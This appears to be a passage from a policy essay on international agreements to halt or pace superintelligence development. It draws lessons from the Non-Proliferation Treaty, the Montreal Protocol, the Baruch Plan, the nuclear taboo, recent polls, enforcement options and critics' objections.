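The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states access to nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb. Article IV recognizes members' right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Each state also gained some assurance that its neighbors would not build a bomb first. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

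The treaty only partly explains why more countries did not build nuclear weapons. American alliances protected West Germany and Japan, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up work that could have led to a bomb. Rewarding countries with civilian nuclear help was also risky. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann later found that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programs.

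An AI agreement could reduce that risk by offering access to existing models instead of chips. Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding members with security and with AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These rewards might attract countries that have no frontier developer, but they would offer less to the United States and China, which already have the technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while its other members agreed not to have them, whereas a halt on superintelligence would restrict the leading countries most.

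The Montreal Protocol of 1987 made staying out expensive. Members had to stop importing ozone-destroying chemicals from nonmembers, and later had to stop exporting to them as well. They could also restrict trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Each new member therefore shrank the market open to nonmembers. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members set up a fund to pay their additional costs. The fund started with $160 million for three years, and members promised another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did.

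The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade limits made each country want to join once enough others had, whereas without them each would have preferred to let others do the work. This resembles the move from the first column of the table to the second. The United States also had good reason to act alone. Official estimates put the benefits to Americans at more than $1 trillion, against costs of about $21 billion, even if no other country took part. For AI, there is no comparable estimate that both supporters and opponents of a halt would accept.

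The Montreal Protocol survived some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, which distant monitoring stations had detected in the air. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and the emissions fell. A hidden AI training run releases no such gas, so it could not be detected this way.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

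The United States made its first proposal to control nuclear weapons when it was the only country that had them. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, beginning with uranium mines. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was in place.

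The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with countries banning the bomb and destroying existing weapons before working out inspections. It also insisted on keeping its veto. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

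The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own program while the United States kept its bombs, with no fixed date for giving them up. Soviet leaders also expected the American side to hold a majority in the new authority. The United States had reason to refuse the Soviet version, which would have required it to give up its bombs with no means of checking whether anyone else was building them.

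Better terms might not have won Stalin's agreement. He had ordered a crash program in August 1945, and his spies had already supplied an American bomb design. Like the weaker state in the game, the Soviet Union believed that it could catch up and that permanent inferiority was worse than the risks of trying. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan that kept him from getting a bomb.

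Rendall and colleagues observe that proposals for an international AI monopoly face some of the same obstacles as the Baruch Plan. China could see a halt that preserved the American lead as a repeat of that plan. The MIRI draft deals with the voting problem by giving the United States and China equal power on its council, but it does not address the American lead. The two sides could take smaller steps at the same time, such as each registering 10 percent of its chips in the same month, so that neither had to go first.

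### Restraint as stigma

States refrain from some actions for reasons other than self-interest. In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages in the spread of a new standard of behavior. During *emergence*, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that a familiar practice is wrong. If they persuade enough governments, usually at least a third, a *cascade* begins, in which other governments join largely because they want the respect of their peers. In the last stage, *internalization*, officials take the standard for granted and hardly discuss it. For example, few governments today would debate whether women should vote.

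The campaign against antipersonnel landmines moved through the first two stages within a decade. About 60 governments supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Finnemore and Sikkink add that a norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain states. A landmine ban still saves lives in the countries that accept it, but a ban on superintelligence would achieve very little if the United States and China stayed out, even if 150 countries without a frontier developer signed.

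#### The nuclear taboo

Nina Tannenwald, another political scientist, argues that stigma helps explain why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation cannot be the only reason, because the United States also chose not to use nuclear weapons against enemies that had none, including North Vietnam in the 1960s and Iraq in 1991. She finds evidence in American officials' records that moral revulsion and fear of world opinion influenced them. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained about the taboo against using nuclear weapons and wanted to get rid of it, which suggests that it had some effect. Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the taboo to peace movements and countries without nuclear weapons.

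Many other scholars think deterrence explains most of the restraint. The two superpowers could destroy each other, and using a bomb on a smaller country might have drawn in its Soviet or Chinese ally. Nuclear weapons were also of little use against guerrillas in a jungle. In a 2015 survey, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested public support for the taboo by asking Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save 20,000 American soldiers. Close to 60 percent approved of a strike that would kill 2 million civilians. The taboo may be stronger among officials than among voters, but the survey shows that it could give way in a war.

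Stigma and deterrence probably both contributed to the non-use of nuclear weapons, and both would be weaker for AI. A nuclear attack is deliberate and visible to everyone, and Hiroshima showed people what it does. Developers would lose control of an AI system by accident, after work that looked like ordinary engineering. Threatening to retaliate against an accident makes little sense, though a state could threaten to retaliate against reckless training. The nuclear taboo also concerns use, and governments that respect it keep thousands of warheads, whereas an AI norm would have to stop them from building dangerous systems at all. The norm against biological weapons is a closer precedent because it also covers building them, but the Soviet Union's secret program suggests that stigma does little when nobody is checking.

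#### Where AI stands

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They write that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. The statement had 1,134 signatures that day, including those of Dario Amodei and two of his co-founders at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher count a day later. thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text.

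The request is for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown, which probably explains why so many people signed it and why OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatories are unusual norm entrepreneurs because the rule they want would restrain their own employers. They know the technology better than most campaigners, but their involvement gives critics like Andrew Ng reason to suspect that the companies are shaping the rules for their own benefit.

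The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further in September, calling on AI companies to coordinate the pace of development in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They said such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But they addressed the companies, over which they have some power, and not foreign governments.

A ban on superintelligence is still in the emergence stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's scheme. They argue that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of states adopt it. That would be about 64 UN members, and far fewer appear to have endorsed a ban. The vaguer idea that people must keep control of AI is further along. Twenty-eight countries acknowledged the danger in the Bletchley Declaration, and Xi has endorsed human control in his own words. Governments give up very little by agreeing with that idea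 until someone defines what it forbids.

#### What the public wants

Public pressure helped bring about the 1963 test ban, and recent polls suggest that Americans would support some kind of limit on AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, published on October 8, 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast," 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats found the pace too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. About 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

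Polls differ on how much Americans want to restrict AI development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A poll from September 2026, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These results are compatible if people object to superintelligence but want other AI development to continue. The difference may also come from the wording, because it is easy to agree that a product should be safe first. Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in support of the institute's figure, but that poll dates from May 2023 and asked a different question, finding that 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity.

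Other surveys point in the opposite direction. The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. In March 2026 a British group, the Social Change Lab, published an experiment in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction made them least willing to act, scoring 14 on a scale where environmental harm scored 100. The experiment preceded the Hugging Face attack in July, so the result might differ today. Even so, a person who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may never write to a politician about it, and politicians respond mostly to people who do. None of these polls shows what people in China think.

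### What enforcement could mean

Some states would break even a popular norm, and the others would need a way to respond. In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, Miotti suggests that members of an agreement use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against any outsider that tries to build superintelligence.

Trade measures are the mildest option. Members could refuse to sell chips to a violator or to buy products that depend on its AI. Governments can impose such measures quickly. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and the company had to disable it. But countries that fear being cut off may build their own chips and models, which would make them harder to influence later. Export controls have already given China a reason to do this.

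Broader sanctions on banks, energy or officials would do more damage, but they would also hurt people who had nothing to do with the violation. Governments often abandon such sanctions when they need the target's help. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan after both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, then lifted most of the sanctions in September 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's support against the Taliban. Both countries kept their weapons. The United States and China are also too important to the world economy for others to isolate for long.

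Sabotage could stop a particular project without open war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another from racing by threatening to disable each other's AI projects, starting with cyberattacks. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop an AI program. The victim might also mistake the attack for the start of a war, and the attack could damage the systems that keep a dangerous model contained.

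Bombing a data center would more reliably stop the work there, at least for a while. In 1981 Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor that it feared would produce plutonium for weapons, and Saddam Hussein responded by expanding a secret program. A government that expected air strikes would similarly put its chips underground or spread them out. An air strike on the United States or China could start a nuclear war. So in practice, states could threaten force only against weaker countries, which would resent a rule that the strongest could break safely.

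The United States and China each have one fairly credible threat against the other, which is to resume the race if the other does. American and Soviet arms control relied on the same threat. The threat works only if each side would notice a violation in time to respond.

### Objections to a moratorium

Scher and colleagues concede that the ban they propose has several drawbacks. Members would give up useful AI capabilities, and the United States would lose its technological lead. Inspections might expose secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence worse, and they describe even a 10 percent chance of extinction as unacceptable. Someone who agreed about the drawbacks but put that chance at one in a million could still reject the ban.

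Many critics expect a rival to cheat. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, calls bans and pauses futile because many countries would never stop while their adversaries continued. Even imperfect inspections could deter cheating. In the first column of the table, a state that cheats gets 0.57 and one that keeps its word gets 0.50. If a rival that catches the cheat immediately joins the race, the cheat gains nothing from its head start and both get 0.28. Cheating is then worse on average than complying once the chance of getting caught exceeds about one in four. Roussel and colleagues do not include inspections in their model, and the calculation fails if the violation is discovered only after the cheat has won. The objection is therefore strongest for small, fast projects, and it will grow stronger as training needs fewer chips.

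A second group of critics wants the United States to keep its lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the country slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack before the United States reached that point, and that an American government would actually use the lead for safety, which they see little sign of in the Trump administration. The lead is only about six to 12 months, which makes it a poor substitute for an agreement but is also a reason not to pause without one. In the game, a state with a large lead has the least to gain from racing, but real leaders rarely believe their lead is safe.

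A halt would also delay benefits. Thierer warns of hidden losses when regulators say no, including products never made, slower growth and fewer chances to learn from mistakes. He cites nuclear power as a technology that regulation held back. The MIRI draft would spare existing models and specialized research, but that would preserve only some of the benefits. Rendall and colleagues quote two researchers who think AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. If they are right, a halt lasting decades could lead to many deaths that faster progress would have prevented. The people most worried about superintelligence often also expect the most from it. They have to argue that the benefits would still be available later, but people who died during the halt would miss them.

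Thierer also considers a global regulator unwise, because controls on computing could require mass surveillance and restrict liberty. Scher and colleagues concede part of this, but expect less authoritarian risk from the agreement they propose than from the present course. Rendall and colleagues see a similar risk without an agreement, since a country that won a monopoly on superintelligence could fall under a dictator. Scher and colleagues' agreement would still carry some of this risk. Its research ban would be the easiest part to abuse, but without the ban the chip limits would probably hold for only a few years.

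Thierer instead proposes constant communication between governments, companies and professional bodies, supported by soft law. This avoids most of these drawbacks, and the incident channel and the joint testing of models already resemble it. But he proposed it in 2023, before the heads of leading AI companies began asking governments for the means to slow them down. Voluntary standards also leave each developer under the competitive pressure that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" say they cannot resist alone.
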